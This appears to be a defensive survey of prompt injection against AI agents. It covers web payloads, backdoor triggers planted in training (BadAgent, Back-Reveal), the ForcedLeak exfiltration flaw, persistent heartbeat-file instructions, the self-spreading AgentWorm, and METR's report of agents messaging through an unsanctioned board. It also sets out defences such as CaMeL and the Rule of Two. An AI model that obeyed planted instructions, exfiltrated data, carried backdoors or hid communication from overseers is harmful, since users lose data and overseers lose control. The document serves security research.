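Unit 42's March 2026 report describes 13 cases from live websites and 22 techniques for hiding or wording injected instructions. The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against a deployed ad-checking system. In its wider data, 28.6% of injections tried to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% tried to destroy data. These figures cover what the injections were meant to do, not whether any agent complied.

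*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, describes ten more pages. One contained a request for a secret API key, another had instructions for a coding agent to delete what looked like a backup folder, and a third had a request for a poem about corn. The most specific contained step-by-step directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Unit 42's report includes the same page, so anyone adding up the cases should count it once.

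Sewani considers the payment page ready to use in an attack because it specifies the amount, the link and every step. It could also be a joke or an experiment, which is how Google describes most of what it found. Sewani also takes similar wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that a small set of templates accounted for 95% of cases, but people copying well-known phrases could also produce this pattern.

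None of the three company reports identifies a victim. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint findings and concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler provide somewhat stronger evidence of criminal intent. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Both manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages, so the estimate based on random pages is too low for an agent that searches for those topics.

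These searches would probably miss a hidden instruction channel. One part of the channel is in the agent's private memory, which a web crawler can't access. The other part may be a page of ordinary-looking tasks with none of the usual phrases, because the agent has already accepted the instruction to follow that page. The lack of known channels on live websites is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

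Agents can also create channels without an outside attacker. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had passed messages to one another through an unsanctioned board.

### Triggers planted during training

Web content can also activate behaviour that someone has already trained into a model. The sleeper-agent experiment described earlier used the year in the prompt as its trigger, but a word on a fetched page could serve the same purpose, even if the page contained no instructions. The attacker can choose when the behaviour starts, but has to decide in advance what it will be.

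In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) calls the large-scale version of this threat "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* command that turns clone soldiers with hidden implants against their leaders. In this hypothetical scenario, many organisations use agents that share a dormant rule. The agents work normally for months. Then a routine-looking email or web page contains the trigger, and every agent that reads it tries to delete all the files and backups it can reach.

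BadAgent demonstrated several parts of this scenario by training agents to respond to triggers in their surroundings, including web pages. When triggered, the agents clicked a malicious element or bought a product chosen by the attacker. The attacks worked more than 85% of the time, and further training on clean data generally didn't remove them. However, in the main experiments, half of the data in the final stage of training was poisoned.

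Back-Reveal, another experiment that Matsuoka reviews, comes closer to a channel. The researchers trained the weights of three open models to react to combinations of two or three ordinary words from a field such as medicine. When the words appeared, the agent looked up what it remembered about the user and sent it out in what seemed to be a normal web request. The server's replies looked relevant but contained cues that steered the agent to gather more.

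These word combinations worked more than 96% of the time and set off the behaviour by accident in less than 0.3% of other cases. The words are ordinary, so a filter would have trouble recognising them as a trigger. But even a 0.2% rate would mean 2,000 accidental activations per million requests, so a defender who monitors outgoing traffic would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The experiment used invented user profiles and isolated tools, so no real data leaked.

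An attacker may not need to control the training process to plant a simple trigger. In another study, 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when the input contained a trigger. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. It is conjecture whether so few could train a large modern model to steal data or delete files.

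The complete Order 66 scenario is also conjecture. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no public incident that went through all its steps and no publicly documented, forensically confirmed case of a trained backdoor in a released model. The success rates from the separate experiments can't simply be multiplied to estimate the danger, because they come from different models and conditions.

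The closest real incident he describes happened in July 2025, when an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. A syntax error stopped the instruction from running. The incident shows that a trusted update can deliver harmful instructions to many agents at once, though it involved no dormant trigger.

Matsuoka also works out which defences would block the scenario. Let $C$ stand for everything that has to go wrong on the agents themselves: they contain a lasting rule, the trigger activates it, they have the power to do serious damage, and recovery fails. The attack also has to reach many agents, and can do so in three ways:

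$$(C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T)\ \vee\ (C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T)\ \vee\ (C \wedge R_P)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". $R_I$ means that a compromised release has spread widely, $R_S$ means that someone has planted the rule in many agents after release, $R_T$ means that the trigger reaches the agents, and $R_P$ means that agents pass the attack to one another.

A perfect filter for triggers in web content would remove $R_T$ and block the first two routes, but agents could still infect each other. Scanning every model release would remove only $R_I$. An independent system that blocks destructive actions would remove $C$, which all three routes need.

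Spread between agents is easy to underestimate. In Matsuoka's example, each infected agent of type N infects on average 0.75 others of type N and 0.40 of type S before someone removes it. Each infected S agent infects 0.55 of type N and 0.45 of type S. Within either type alone, the infection would die out, because each agent infects fewer than one other. Together, the number of infections eventually grows each generation by a factor of

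$$\frac{(0.75+0.45)+\sqrt{(0.75-0.45)^2+4\times0.40\times0.55}}{2}\approx 1.09$$

The figures are invented, but they show why an operator can't judge the risk by testing each kind of agent separately. Reducing the traffic between the two types can stop the growth. If each N agent infected 0.20 S agents instead of 0.40, the factor would fall to about 0.96 and the infection would die out.

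## Limiting what the model can fetch and what fetched text can do

A hidden instruction channel works only if the model keeps reading text that an outsider can change. An operator can restrict what the model fetches, so that outsiders control less of the text it reads. The operator can also assume that some hostile text will get through, and restrict what the model can do after reading it.

### Fetch policies from strictest to loosest

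A model with no network access reads only what its operator and users give it. An outsider can't change that text directly, but a user may paste in text from a web page or upload a document without noticing that it contains hidden instructions.

A slightly looser policy lets the model read a fixed snapshot of documents. The operator downloads them once, reviews them and lists their hashes in a manifest, as it does for the model package. Someone who planted an instruction before the download may still influence the model, but can't send it anything new until the operator refreshes the snapshot. If the operator refreshes it every night without review, the attacker can deliver new instructions once a day. Reviewing only the changed passages is manageable for manuals, but probably not for prices or news.

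An allowlist lets the model fetch live pages only from sites the operator has named. An outsider can still change what the model reads by posting on one of those sites, breaking into one, or taking over one whose domain name has lapsed.

The operator can instead let the model open only addresses that the user typed or a search index returned. The model then can't follow a link on a fetched page or open a web address from a planted note. But outsiders still write most of the pages it can open, and they can manipulate search results, as the two campaigns Zscaler found did. An attacker could also plant an unusual search phrase instead of an address and publish a page that ranks first for it.

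Under open browsing, the model can follow any link and write its own web addresses. Anyone who can publish a page may be able to change what the model reads.

### ForcedLeak and the weaknesses of allowlists

A domain on an allowlist can change owners. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker would write instructions in the description field of a public web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent would also carry out the hidden instructions, looking up sensitive customer records and sending them to a domain on Salesforce's allowlist. The domain's registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5.

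Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for the flaw. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce, according to the news site Salesforce Ben. Other operators can reduce this risk by removing unused entries from their trusted lists and tracking when the remaining domains expire.

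The allowlist in ForcedLeak controlled where the agent could send data. The hostile text came in through a public form, so a list of approved websites would not have kept it out. In April 2026, Capsule Security showed that attackers could also use public forms to extract company data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026).

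A site can also carry text from strangers even while its trusted owner controls it. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT used GitHub for this reason. WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents, puts injections into posts on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues ran an unprotected agent on WASP with four OpenAI models. The injections diverted the agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases, including cases where it did not finish the attacker's task.

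Kolluri and colleagues then hid the users' posts from the model that chose the actions, but left the site's own buttons and menus visible. No attack succeeded. The tasks were easy to do without seeing the posts, since the agent only had to upvote a post or comment on it. In practice, an operator would also have to know which parts of each approved site outsiders can write, including the advertisements.

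### Outgoing requests

Fetching a page also sends the requested address to a server, which can record it. If the model can write its own addresses or search queries, it can put private data in them.

Researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg hid instructions in a blog post as white text on a white background. An agent that read the post could be made to look up a secret in a company's internal files and send it to the researchers' server with its ordinary web search tool. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches*, the researchers tried 1,068 variants of the attack on each model. Some models resisted nearly all of them, others consistently obeyed, and the larger models weren't reliably safer.

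If an address has room for $L$ characters and the model can choose each from $k$ symbols, one request can carry

$$L\log_2 k\ \text{bits}$$

With 200 characters and 64 symbols, that makes 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, which is enough for several passwords.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that the agent constructs. This prevents most leaks through web addresses, but the choice of address still carries some information. If an attacker has 1,024 pages in the search index, the model can reveal $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits by opening one of them. A random 16-character password made from 95 keyboard symbols contains about 105 bits, so 11 requests would be enough to reveal it. The operator should therefore also limit the number of requests, and preferably block them all once private data is in the context.

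A separate program should enforce these limits, because a model that has followed an injected instruction may not follow its own rules. Unlike the Copilot safeguard that Reprompt bypassed, the program has to check every request, including redirects and images that load automatically when the application displays an answer. Reading a snapshot stored on the operator's own machines avoids the problem because it sends nothing outside.

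### Meta's Rule of Two

An agent that reads hostile text can leak data only if it has something private to send and a way to send it. Meta turned this into a rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
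- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An email assistant normally has all three properties. Its operator could remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, or B by running the assistant in a test environment without real data. To remove C, the operator could let the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human approval or another reliable check.

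An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening the company's files. Any hostile text it fetched is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send the files anywhere.

The rule is easy to apply but rather crude. An agent with only A and B can still give its user false information, and one with only A and C can send spam. Meta says the rule isn't meant to cover either problem, and cautions that users may approve actions without reading the warning. Starting a new session also resets the count, even though a saved memory could carry hostile text into the new session.

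### Comparing suppliers with an ordinary agent

Suppose Maya, who buys parts for a factory, asks an agent to compare the price of 500 brackets on three suppliers' websites with the price in last year's contract and email the result to her manager, Dana. This task involves untrusted pages, a private file and outgoing email, so under the Rule of Two a person would have to approve the email.

An ordinary agent works in a loop. It opens the contract and then each supplier's page, adding each result to the context after Maya's request. The model chooses its next action based on all this text. Supplier B's page contains a hidden instruction to send the contract to an outside address. If the model follows it, the agent emails the contract and may then finish the comparison as usual. The email tool accepts any recipient, so only the model's judgment can prevent the leak.

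### A reader without tools and a plan fixed in advance

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives Maya's request and can call tools, but is never given the web pages. Those go to a reader model, which answers questions about them but has no tools. Even if supplier B's text takes complete control of the reader, the reader can't send an email.

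The reader's answer still has to get back to the privileged model. AI News (2026) describes a version in which a small model strips out hidden formatting and passes on a plain-text summary. If that small model is compromised, it can copy the attacker's instruction into the summary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to prevent this. The system can restrict the answer to a safe form, such as a number, or store it under a name, such as "price_B", which the privileged model can use without seeing the answer itself. Ordinary software fills in the value when a tool needs it.

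Each page should have its own reader. If one reader handled all three pages, supplier B's text could change the prices reported for A and C. With separate readers, that text can falsify only B's price, which supplier B could also do by openly publishing a false price.

The privileged model can also write the whole plan before the agent fetches anything, so an instruction on a web page comes too late to add a step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that when a reader is combined with a fixed plan, an injection can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong.

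A wrong answer can still do damage. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant plans to email today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the content of the email, though not the recipient.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from and who may see it. For Maya's task, the privileged model would write a short program along these lines:

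```
contract = read_file("bracket contract")
offers = []
for address in supplier_addresses:
    page = fetch(address)
    offers.append(reader("unit price", page))
table = compare(offers, contract)
send_email(to=dana, body=table)
```

The three web addresses and Dana's name come from Maya's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps the pages away from the model that wrote it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers. When the program combines $x$ and $y$ into $z$, the tags combine too:

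$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sources}(z) &= \text{sources}(x)\cup\text{sources}(y)\\
\text{readers}(z) &= \text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)
\end{aligned}
$$

Anyone may read the suppliers' prices, but only Maya and Dana may read the contract. The comparison table therefore has four sources and two permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. For email, the policy might be

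$$\text{recipients}\subseteq\text{readers}(\text{body})$$

The interpreter allows the message to Dana. If Maya also wanted to send the table to the cheapest supplier, the interpreter would stop the program or ask her first, because the table reveals the contract price. Another policy could require every recipient's address to come from a trusted source, so the program couldn't use an address from supplier B's page without approval.

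The hidden instruction on supplier B's page can no longer trigger an email. It can still make the reader report a price of one cent, which would give Dana a misleading table. The tags record which page the price came from, but CaMeL can't verify that the price is correct.

### Gaps in the tracking

A program can reveal a private value without copying it. Suppose it opens one page on a supplier's site if the contract price is above $4 and another if it's below. The supplier can see which page the program opened, and so learns whether the price is above $4. Neither web address contains private data, so tags that follow only copied data won't catch the leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes an example in which an injected answer selects the branch and reveals one bit of private notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a similar gap in CaMeL's tracking when a program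 skips a branch.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and the user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent without either agent's planner seeing it. It then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

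The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving planner.

### How secure and how useful these designs are

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents facing injections, for several agents and ran 949 attack cases per model. They left out policies on individual tool calls, so the results mainly measure whether injections could change the agents' steps.

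| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Better models seem to be better at writing a program for data they haven't seen, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

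*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks labels but plans one step at a time. Its planner can read text hidden in variables if it needs to, but the system then treats the context as untrusted and restricts what the agent can do. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Practical attacks got through when the policy checks were turned off, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself.

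A successor called Prudentia gives the planner the policies in advance, so it can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to such systems, because ordinary agents also depend on people to approve important actions. With nobody available to approve actions, an ordinary agent using the model o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

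Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document as trusted. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so a hidden eleventh job would also become trusted unless the user spotted it.

### When the page has to determine the next step

Suppose supplier C's page gives no price for more than 400 brackets and instead has a quote form for buyers to fill in. A person would fill it in, but CaMeL's program has no step for the form because the privileged model wrote the program without knowing the form existed.

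Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a benchmark of 60 tasks like this. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
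|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks fetched text as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's tool permissions as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Starts with a plan and checks proposed changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AgentDyn shows the worst case for CaMeL, since every task in AgentDyn needs a new plan partway through. AgentDojo is a much easier test, because Li and colleagues found that only six of its 97 tasks do. To judge which benchmark is closer to its own work, an operator would have to count how many of its tasks have steps that depend on a page's content. CaMeL suits a job like collecting prices from known pages, but not a general web assistant.

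A planner can keep the plan fixed by writing branches in advance for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to adapt CaMeL for agents that click and type on a screen. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the system retained up to 57% of frontier models' performance.

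More branches in an agent's program also give an attacker more to choose from. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's program already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. This attack, which they call branch steering, adds no new steps to the program. It is hard to write policies against it because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site.

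Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents must be able to change their plans, since even a missing software package can break a fixed one. They suggest having another model approve each change based only on a short structured description of it, without seeing the raw web page. This would give an attacker much less room to influence the decision, though any free text copied into the description could still carry an injection.

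*ActGuard* (2026) checks each action before the agent carries it out. If a tool or argument looks unexpected, it searches for the text that prompted it, removes passages it confirms as malicious and has the agent choose again. It kept attack success low on AgentDyn with three models while still letting them change their plans. Unlike CaMeL, it has to detect an attack to stop it, so it can't guarantee protection against unfamiliar ones.

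### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers also train models to give instructions different levels of authority. The system prompt normally ranks highest, followed by the user's request, and text returned by tools should have no authority. In one method, SecAlign, the training data pairs an answer that follows the user with one that follows an injected instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second.

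This doesn't require a fixed plan, so the agent can still respond to what it reads. Meta used the method to train a version of Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDyn, it completed 55% of tasks, compared with 10% for the original, and the share of successful attacks fell from 11.9% to 9.0%. On the easier AgentDojo, 1.9% of attacks succeeded against it. Of the defences they tested, Li and colleagues considered it the best balance of security and usefulness.

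The strongest recent models do better still. None of the 949 attacks in the first table succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. By the rule of three for tests with no failures, the true success rate of attacks like these against GPT-5.5 is probably below $3/949$, or about 0.3%.

But low rates can have other causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 2.1% may partly reflect a lack of skill, since it completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, so its 1.5% may not carry over to normal use.

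The benchmarks also use fixed attacks, and Li and colleagues think that many newer models have trained on the common ones. A real attacker can keep adjusting the wording. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who did this defeated a combination of two training methods every time, and got past 12 other defences about as easily. Even without any adjustment, a 1.5% success rate over 100 independent attempts gives

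$$1-0.985^{100}\approx 78\%$$

chance of at least one success. Someone who controls a page that thousands of agents read can easily make that many attempts.

Training a model to resist injected instructions is still useful inside a design like CaMeL, because supplier B's hidden text can still falsify the reader's answer. A reader that usually ignores instructions on the page would return the real price more often. Xiang and colleagues expect narrow jobs like this to be easier to train for than resistance to every possible injection, because the developer knows in advance what the model will read and what kind of answer it should give.

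## Stopping instructions from surviving between sessions

A hidden instruction channel keeps working across sessions only if the instruction to check it again is saved somewhere. When the model's weights are fixed, that instruction has to be in a persistent store, meaning any memory, file, schedule or tool description that survives a session and that the agent reads later. If an operator keeps hostile text out of these stores, an injection ends with the session in which it happened.

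### Where agents keep text between sessions

This table describes a typical personal agent, following OpenClaw where designs differ.

| Store | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup and personality files | The owner and the agent itself | At the start of every session | Highest, as part of the system prompt |
| Scheduled tasks | The owner and the agent | At set times, often with no user present | The agent treats them as the owner's orders |
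| Installed skills (add-on instructions and scripts) | Whoever published the skill, and sometimes the agent | At startup or when a task needs them | Medium for the text, but scripts run with the agent's full permissions |
| Long-term memory | The agent, often from material it has just read | Every session, or when an entry seems relevant | Lowest in principle |
| Retrieval database | Anyone whose documents the operator adds, and sometimes the agent | When an entry resembles the current task | Reference material, though a model may obey instructions in it |
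| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | Whenever the model chooses a tool | Often part of the system prompt |

OpenClaw doesn't enforce this ranking. Zhang, Wei and colleagues point out in *AgentWorm* (2026) that it loads startup files, skills and memory into the same system prompt without checking whether anyone has altered them. A skill can also include a setup step that has the agent edit its startup file, which moves the skill's text to the highest rank.

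The position of planted text in the prompt also affects how often models obey it. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, searched the source code of three agent frameworks and found 31 stores that an attacker could use. The frameworks loaded 26 of them into the user's part of the prompt, where models obeyed planted text more often than in the system prompt. Zha and Wang give no rates for this comparison, and they withhold the frameworks' names while the developers work on fixes.

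Limiting who may write to a store doesn't always help, because an attacker can get the owner to write to it. OpenClaw, for example, lets only the owner create scheduled jobs. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an attacker who emails a tip about a daily "health check" that reports to a certain web address. The agent saves a note about the tip. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a job that reports to the attacker. In a small trial, a model received the note with OpenClaw's warning about untrusted content and still created the attacker's job 19 times out of 20.

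### HiddenLayer's scheduled-task demonstration

In February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could give OpenClaw a lasting instruction. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) had a user ask the agent to summarise the page. Hidden text on the page imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses for the model's own reasoning, and the agent, without asking the user first, ran a command that downloaded a script.

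The script added instructions to the heartbeat file, OpenClaw's list of routine tasks. From then on, the agent kept checking HiddenLayer's server for new tasks, much as in Agent Commander a month later. For one task, it sent the user's stored access keys to the server.

The heartbeat file let the attackers send later orders in plain English, and it carried over into every new chat. They didn't strictly need it, because the script could already do anything on the computer.

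### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested whether planted text could survive restarts and spread from one agent to another. They ran several copies of OpenClaw version 2026.3.12 on an isolated machine, connected by a simulated chat channel. An infected agent tried to get another agent to add the text to its own startup file. It shared a web page, recommended a malicious skill or sent the text directly, with up to three attempts of eight turns each.

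One part of the text made the agent carry out a task at the start of each session, such as collecting details about the computer or fetching new instructions from a web address. The other part made the agent pass on the whole text when it replied in a shared channel.

There were 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the text stayed in the startup file, the task ran after a restart and the agent passed the text on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The success rate was 82% for malicious skills, 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. All five models were open-weight and from early 2026 or before, so the rates may be lower for the strongest current models.

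In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times. The text remained in all 90 trials, and the agents carried out the task again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

The text also spread from agent to agent. In chains of up to five agents, the skill route reached 4.8 agents on average. Direct messages reached only 3.0, because each model reworded the text a little and the orders gradually turned into suggestions.

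### Agents that carry an instruction without running it

An operator might restrict the commands an agent can run. Zhang and colleagues tried this with four of the models. They separately tried a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that discards all file changes when the session ends.

| Step | No added defence | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text stays in the startup file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
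| The task runs after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent passes the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands brought the overall success rate to zero, but only because an attack had to complete all three steps to count as a success. The agents still kept the text and spread it almost as often as before, since OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool that the restriction doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. A carrier can infect an unrestricted agent, and it will start running the task itself if its operator ever relaxes the restriction on its commands.

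Written rules in the agent's own files helped less than the sandbox. The strictest set, which forbade the agent to change its files at outsiders' request, lowered the attacks' success rate from 65% to 37%.

Few operators seem to use the sandbox. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub in April 2026 turned it on, though public files may not be typical. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that versions since the end of March use a sandbox automatically if the machine has the necessary software and the user hasn't chosen otherwise. But Matsuoka, writing in August, cites OpenClaw documentation that lists sandboxing as off by default, so operators should check the setting on each machine.

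Cleaning infected agents one by one may not keep up with the spread. Suppose each agent contacts $k$ others per round and infects each with probability $p$, while operators clean a fraction $\gamma$ of infected agents per round. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, the share of agents infected settles at

$$I^{*} = 1-\frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1+kp)}$$

With Kimi-K2.5's rate of $p=0.4$, five contacts and half of the infected agents cleaned every round, this gives

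$$I^{*} = 1-\frac{0.693}{1.099}\approx 37\%$$

By the same formula, $p$ would have to fall below 0.2 for the infection to die out. The model leaves out people who notice odd messages and treats every agent as equally connected, so real outbreaks would probably be slower. But the calculation shows why it's better to stop the text from being saved than to keep removing it.

### Zombie Agents and memory that keeps changing

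Many agents delete or summarise old text to save space, which might also remove planted instructions. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on web agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash.

One agent kept only its most recent text in memory, so ordinary injections dropped out within a few rounds. The Zombie Agents instruction was to reread the attacker's page before every action. Each rereading put a fresh copy of the instruction into memory, so it was still there in every later round.

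Another agent stored its experiences in a database of 3,000 entries and retrieved the ones most similar to the current task. The attackers wrapped their instruction in sentences about many common topics, so that the agent would retrieve it during unrelated tasks. After 300 tasks designed to lead the agent to the attackers' page, the database held about 240 copies of the instruction. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious. Few real agents would visit the same page hundreds of times, so an actual attacker would probably be less successful.

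Rewriting the agent's history reduced the attack's success more than deletion did. The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent stored its history word for word, but in only 3% to 15% when the agent rewrote it as short reflections or lessons. At those lower rates, the attack would still have a 46% to 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent rounds.

Rewriting also hides where the text came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that restates a web page in its own words, producing a note that looks like one of the agent's own. Software that inspects only the note cannot detect that its content came from the web page.

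### Read-only startup files

An old rule in computer security is that a program should not be able to change the instructions it is running. McCauley and colleagues recommend the same for agents, so that the owner can edit the startup file through a separate approved route but the agent cannot edit it.

Software outside the model has to enforce this for shell commands as well as the agent's file-editing tool. The operator can also add the startup file's hash to the model package's signed manifest and refuse to start the agent if the hash doesn't match.

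A complete ban is harder to apply to scheduled tasks because people want their assistants to set reminders. Zha and Wang propose letting the agent write short-lived task notes that expire automatically and can't contain tool calls, permission changes or rules for later sessions.

### Recording where each memory came from

Agents need to write to memory, so the software should record the source of each entry and keep that record when the agent summarises or combines entries. The firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) stores each memory's source, trust level and rewrite history, and checks them before the agent takes a risky action.

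Showing these labels to the model works well with some models and poorly with others. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as an office assistant across 60 simulated sessions and planted 150 false items per model, such as a new bank account for a supplier. In one version, the model saw a label on each memory. In another, the software also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory couldn't start an action, and the user had to confirm any payment or message that relied on one.

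| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | With visible labels | With enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

When a model was shown both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it always used the trusted one. Labels mostly failed when the model had only an untrusted entry. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably get past visible labels more often. Enforcement doesn't depend on how the planted text is worded, so its results are more likely to hold against such an attacker.

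### Approvals that show the source

Enforcement still depends on the person who approves requests. Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of the bad requests, the rate rose to 15%.

The approval request should show where each important detail came from. In the health-check example, the owner would see a request for the scheduled job they had asked for, so to spot the problem they would need to see that the web address came from a stranger's email. Maloyan and Namiot propose computing a hash over the exact action, including its target and the data behind it, and having the owner approve that hash once through a separate device. The approval would not cover a second job or a different address. So far they have tested this design only with mock-ups of parts of OpenClaw.

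Motwani's system requires the user's approval before the agent uses an untrusted memory. Requiring approval when the agent saves the memory would be stricter, but would interrupt the user about many facts that never matter. For startup files, scheduled tasks and skills, the operator should require approval before the agent saves them, because they can take effect without a further request from the user.

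### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The server sends a description of each tool, which the model reads when deciding what to call. Whoever runs the server can offer a harmless description, wait for the user to approve the tool and then replace the description with one that contains instructions. *MCP-38* (2026) calls this a rug pull and reports that current clients don't alert users when a description changes. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that the protocol has no way to pin a description to a particular version.

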